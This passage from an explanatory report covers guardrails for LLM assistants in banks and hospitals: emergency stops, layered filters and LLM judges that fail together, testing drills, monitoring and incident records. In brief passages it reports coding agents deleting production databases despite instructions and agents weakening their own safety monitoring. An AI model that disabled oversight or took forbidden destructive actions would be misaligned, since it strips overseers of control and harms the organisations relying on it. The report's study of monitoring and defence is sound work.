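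The wording became stronger at each step. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as respondents who said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The headline then referred to banks instead of respondents and replaced "least prepared" with "lack". The respondents were professionals, many of them senior, at American banks of all sizes. The report doesn't state how the company recruited them or how many banks they worked for, so several could work for the same bank. Wolters Kluwer also benefits if banks feel unprepared.

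When the survey's 230 respondents had to name one weakness, about a third named their plans for stopping a model, well above the quarter that an even split would give. The number of banks with a working emergency stop is still unknown.

### Whether a stop keeps harm small

With the refund fault, an emergency stop largely prevents further damage, so a fast stop keeps the total harm small. This is less true of the assistant's other work.

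An emergency stop can help only after a person or a piece of software detects the fault. A surge in refunds is easy to see, but a small rise in wrongful refusals can go unnoticed. Suppose an update makes the assistant wrongly recommend refusing payment relief to five more borrowers a day, and reviewers accept the recommendations. If the bank compares outcomes only every two months, about 300 borrowers will have lost their relief before anyone notices. Stopping the assistant in a second rather than an hour would not help them.

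People also have to be willing to use the emergency stop. An employee may hesitate because a false alarm would cause an outage that everyone can see, and waiting ten minutes may show that nothing was wrong. Knight's staff kept the system running while they looked for a repair, as engineers naturally do. The bank can make stopping easier by writing down the threshold for it, running regular drills, and never punishing anyone for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary.

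Stopping every copy of the assistant doesn't remove what the copies have already written. A bad recommendation may still be in a borrower's file, and staff may act on it the next morning. The bank should mark everything the assistant has produced since the fault began, so that staff check it before using it.

Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. For refunds, stopping is clearly safer, because a delay of a few hours hurts few people. But suppose a hospital uses an LLM to sort incoming messages by urgency and finds that the model misjudges 2% of them. If the hospital switches it off and nobody is free to sort the messages, staff will answer them in the order they arrived, and patients with chest pain will have to wait their turn. The hospital would probably do better to keep the model running, send doubtful messages to a nurse and bring in more staff before stopping it. Similarly,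 the bank can keep accepting applications for payment relief while blocking the assistant's recommendations.

The harm done before the stop may not be reversible. If the bank recovers 70% of the £24,000, it still loses £7,200, and some customers who have already spent the money will go overdrawn when the bank takes it back. The bank can reopen a wrongly refused relief case and remove the late fees, but it can't easily return a home it has repossessed and sold. If the assistant has sent one customer's address to a violent former partner, stopping it even a second later doesn't protect that customer, so the bank has to prevent the message by limiting which records the assistant can open.

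## Combining guardrails and checking that they work

An emergency stop comes too late for some harms, so the bank needs several guardrails between its assistant and a customer. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as having multiple protections, so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. An extra guardrail helps only if it catches cases the others miss.

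### The layer calculation

Suppose a filter misses 1.4% of harmful messages, and reviewers miss 40% of the harmful messages that reach them. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the bank can multiply miss rates only if the layers fail independently. Here, that means a message that fooled the filter is no harder for reviewers than any other. The general formula is:

share that gets past both = filter's miss rate × reviewers' miss rate on the messages the filter missed

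| Reviewers' miss rate on messages the filter missed | Share that gets past both | Harmful messages that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent failures) | 0.56% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 1.26% | 12.6 |
| 100% (reviewers add nothing) | 1.40% | 14 |

Reviewers who miss 90% of the harmful messages that get past the filter could still do well in a test that uses ordinary cases. A politely worded fraud attempt, for example, may contain nothing that either the filter or a busy reviewer would flag.

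The calculation also assumes that reviewers see everything the filter lets through, but the bank's staff see only 2,000 of 100,000 messages a day. If only seven of the 14 messages the filter misses reach a reviewer, an average of 9.8 get through (the seven nobody reviews, plus the 40% of the other seven that reviewers miss), even if the filter and the reviewers fail independently.

### Evidence that guardrails fail together

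Parts rarely fail independently, even when separate teams build them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Programs written by AI models also tend to fail together. In a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

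In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested guardrails for agents on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were LLM judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Expected joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
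| Fixed rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules were less accurate than either judge, yet pairing them with a judge let through only a quarter as many bad actions as pairing two judges. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with one judge count as about 2.1.

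When layers differ greatly in accuracy, this number is high even if they fail together. In the 90% example, the bank's filter and reviewers score 1.69, only slightly above the lowest score they could get, 1.65. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result.

Buying the second judge from another company did not solve the problem, since an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.4 layers. A guardrail's accuracy on its own also poorly predicted how much it would add to the others. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Before buying another filter, the bank should test it on the cases its current guardrails miss.

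These results don't show that fixed rules and a judge will always fail independently. No attacker was adapting to the guardrails, and the rules missed 52.9% of bad actions in a field they weren't written for. On examples from another research team, the rules and judges overlapped much more. Yang's study also had no human reviewers, so the bank has to measure for itself how often its filter and its staff miss the same cases.

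Human review also affects how the bank should score a filter. One judge in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If reviewers missed 40% of these referrals, the miss rate would be about 4.8%.

### What another layer costs

Each extra filter can block harmless messages that the others would pass. In the earlier filter example, the stricter filter missed 14 harmful messages a day and let through about 91,700 harmless ones. Suppose the bank adds a second filter that wrongly blocks 4% of those harmless messages. It would block about 3,670 more harmless messages a day to catch at most 14 harmful ones, or at least 260 for each harmful one caught. If staff spent three minutes checking each extra block, they would need 183 hours a day, more than three times the hours the eight reviewers have.

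Combined safeguards can refuse more harmless prompts and stop fewer attacks than separate tests predict. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a combination of seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard in separate tests. The researchers had matched these prompts to harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably meet fewer refusals. Attacks on a combination of six layers succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from separate tests.

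Filters that run one after another make customers wait longer. The bank can run them side by side so that customers wait only for the slowest one, but it then has to pay for running every filter on every message.

### Testing the whole system

Six kinds of test give different evidence about the combined system.

| Test | What the bank does | Evidence it gives | What a supervisor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
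| Trial run without live effect | Lets the assistant process real cases while staff make the actual decisions | Errors on real traffic | The assistant's proposals beside the staff's decisions |
| Gradual release | Starts with few customers and limited powers | Faults that appear only when customers respond | The conditions for each expansion, and the results |
| Planted cases | Sends cases with known answers through every guardrail | Which layer caught each case, and what got past them all | The cases and the results for each layer |
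| Timed stop drill | Creates a fault in a safe copy of the system | The time from the fault to the last harmful action | Time records for the alert, decision, halt and restart |
| Retest after a change | Runs the same cases on the old and new versions | What the change improved or broke | Test dates matched to the list of changes |
| Incident review | Traces one failure through every guardrail | Why each guardrail failed or held | The original logs, the repair and a test of the repair |

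**Trial runs.** IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow, including its use of tools, as well as its final output. In one of its case studies, testers checked whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal restricted data. They used seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business. The bank could similarly log in as one customer and try to learn another's balance.

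Some industries require long trials. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reports that air traffic services often simulate a system change for several weeks without an incident before they use it. A trial without incidents is persuasive only if it includes dangerous cases, so the bank should add some. The bank's reviewers also have to make the comparison, and checking 500 cases a day at three minutes each takes 25 hours, nearly half of their time. A trial can't show how a customer reacts to the assistant's refusal, because the customer never receives it.

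IMDA suggests gradual release, with access expanded in stages by users, tools or systems. In October 2025, Singapore's Government Technology Agency released two coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without extra tool connections. It built central logging during this phase, before it began extending access to other agencies. The account describes lessons about configuration and the burden of approvals, but gives no failure rates.

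A small release limits damage but reveals rare faults slowly. If the bank starts with 1,000 messages a day, a fault that affects one message in 10,000 will appear about once every ten days.

The bank already plants errors in the review queue to test its staff. It can use the same method to test whether reviewers catch the harmful messages that the filter misses. At a 1.4% miss rate, running about 7,100 harmful test messages through the filter automatically would produce about 100 misses. The bank can plant these among the reviewers' cases, along with 100 harmful messages that the filter caught. If reviewers miss 90% of the first set but only 40% of the second, they tend to miss the same messages as the filter. The test would take about ten hours of staff time.

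**Stop drills.** *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes quarterly drills with recorded times. It also suggests deliberately stopping agents and feeding them corrupted tool results to see whether the other controls respond. The bank should time the whole sequence, because finding the person with authority to stop the assistant can take longer than stopping it.

A drill can also show that no stop would be fast enough. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. A stop that took two minutes would have been too late, but denying the agent permission to delete backups would have saved them.

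**Retests.** IMDA advises organisations to define what triggers a review, such as a model update, a new tool, worse performance or a change in the law. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes such as refining a prompt. For the bank's relief decisions, though, even a minor prompt change should trigger an automatic rerun of the standard cases, because it can alter the model's bias.

A model can also change without the deployer's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each reply. The bank should log that name every time and retest when it changes.

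A newer model isn't necessarily a better guardrail. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 bad actions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Part of that difference may come from the way Yang delivered the tasks, since Sonnet 4.6 had raised only 6 false alarms in an earlier run.

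Retesting delays useful changes as well as harmful ones, so the bank needs a short set of tests to run before an urgent security repair goes live and a longer set it can finish afterwards.

**Incident reviews.** Public reports often lack the details needed to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need structured information such as the user's prompts. To investigate a wrong refund, the bank would also need the model version, the tool calls, the rules that applied and what the reviewer saw.

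In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The bank should therefore keep its logs in a system the assistant cannot change.

### Monitoring abilities shared across uses

Organisations usually monitor each use of AI separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring for healthcare. This approach tracks abilities that several uses share, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts.

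Their argument starts from a difference between older medical AI and LLMs. Developers trained each older model for one task on data from a particular population, and its performance fell as its patient population changed. An LLM uses the same general abilities for many tasks, so a weakness in summarising could affect discharge notes, appointment records and instructions to patients. Separate teams might each see a few errors and never connect them.

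Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital where all three kinds of summary occasionally omit information. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input is too long, so it shortens the input for every summarising task.

A calculation shows why combining reports can help. Suppose the bank's assistant writes 1,000 summaries a month in each of three services, and 10 per service normally omit something important. A rough test of an increase is:

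z = (observed errors − expected errors) ÷ √expected errors

| Change in one month | z for one affected service | z for all three combined |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 10 to 15 in every service | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Errors rise from 10 to 15 in one service only | 1.6 | 0.9 |

With the usual cut-off of 1.96, combining the services reveals the shared fault but makes the local one harder to see. The bank should therefore look at the services both together and separately. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

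To keep the work manageable, they suggest that LLM judges and automatic measures screen outputs often, and that people review the flagged cases. But if the judge makes the same mistake as the model it checks, which is the weakness Yang measured, no reviewer sees the case. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of outputs that the judge did not flag.

The case for capability-based monitoring is reasonable but untested. The hospital example is hypothetical, and Kellogg and colleagues report no trial of whether the method finds faults sooner or prevents harm. They also do not say which abilities to track or what error rate should trigger an alarm. A deployer could compare the two methods with little effort by applying both to the same past logs and checking which would have found known faults first.

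### How little medical research uses trials

There is much research on LLMs in medicine, but little of it uses the kinds of study that best predict effects in practice. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) classified 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026.

| Type of study | Publications | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
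| Randomised controlled trials | 84 | 0.7% |
| Other clinical trials | 4 | Less than 0.1% |
| Observational studies | 208 | 1.8% |
| All three types | 296 | 2.5% |

Among publications about safety guardrails, the share was only 0.71%. Research on medical agents included 678 publications, of which seven met the standard.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the total includes reviews and commentaries that were not meant to test a system. The categories also describe a study's design, not its setting. For example, the trial of automation bias in Pakistan was randomised, but its doctors diagnosed written cases. The number of studies of systems in real use could therefore be lower or higher than 296.

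The best-designed studies often tested outdated models. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer no longer updates, and only half identified the version precisely. The typical trial tested a model released 21 months before publication. A hospital can still learn from these trials how doctors respond to bad advice, but it needs its own tests to measure how often its current model gives bad advice.

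### Which guardrails failed or held

Public incident records mostly don't show which guardrails work, though they should. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. In 390 of them (80%), the sources don't show whether a control worked.

The rest can't provide a success rate either, because organisations seldom report when a control works. If a cap blocks 500 bad refunds and one gets through, the public may hear only about that one. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how effective controls are. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

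Individual records are still useful for designing tests. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A deployer can test whether its own agent could violate similar instructions. The registry also contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. InjecAgent, a widely known security test with 1,054 cases, includes only attacks, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a database by mistake.

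Telukunta and colleagues examined 62 failures and found that 51 (82%) involved more than one layer of control. This supports testing the layers together, but the layers are categories from the researchers' own framework, such as human supervision and daily operations. An AI model did the initial coding, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The figure also doesn't measure how often a second layer prevented harm, because prevented harm rarely becomes a public incident.

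Better data would require organisations to report in a common form. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap. The bank can start with its own records by noting which guardrails checked each bad case, which one caught it and what would have happened otherwise, so that near misses also count as evidence.

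### When documents replace tests

Firms need written records because a supervisor can't inspect a test without a record of it. A Singapore industry handbook on AI risk calls for testing before deployment, monitoring and contingency plans, and traceable changes, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. But a firm could produce a polished document for each of these and still learn very little about its system.

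Firms may favor documents over tests because documents are easier to produce and can't fail in the same way. The bank's contingency plan may name the person who can stop the assistant, but a drill may show that this person takes 25 minutes to answer the phone. Knight Capital had certified its controls before its trading failure.

Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and treat missing documents as missing controls. Telukunta and colleagues used public material to score 35 companies' agent systems and placed all of them in the lowest maturity band. They counted anything without published evidence as absent, so the low scores may reflect what the companies publish more than what they do.

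A supervisor can get better evidence by choosing some of the planted cases, watching a drill at short notice and asking for the original time records. It should also ask which tests failed and what the bank changed as a result. A bank that has never recorded a failed test may have an excellent system, but it is more likely to have easy tests. Supervisors should not punish a bank merely for finding a fault, because that would give staff a reason to keep the tests easy.
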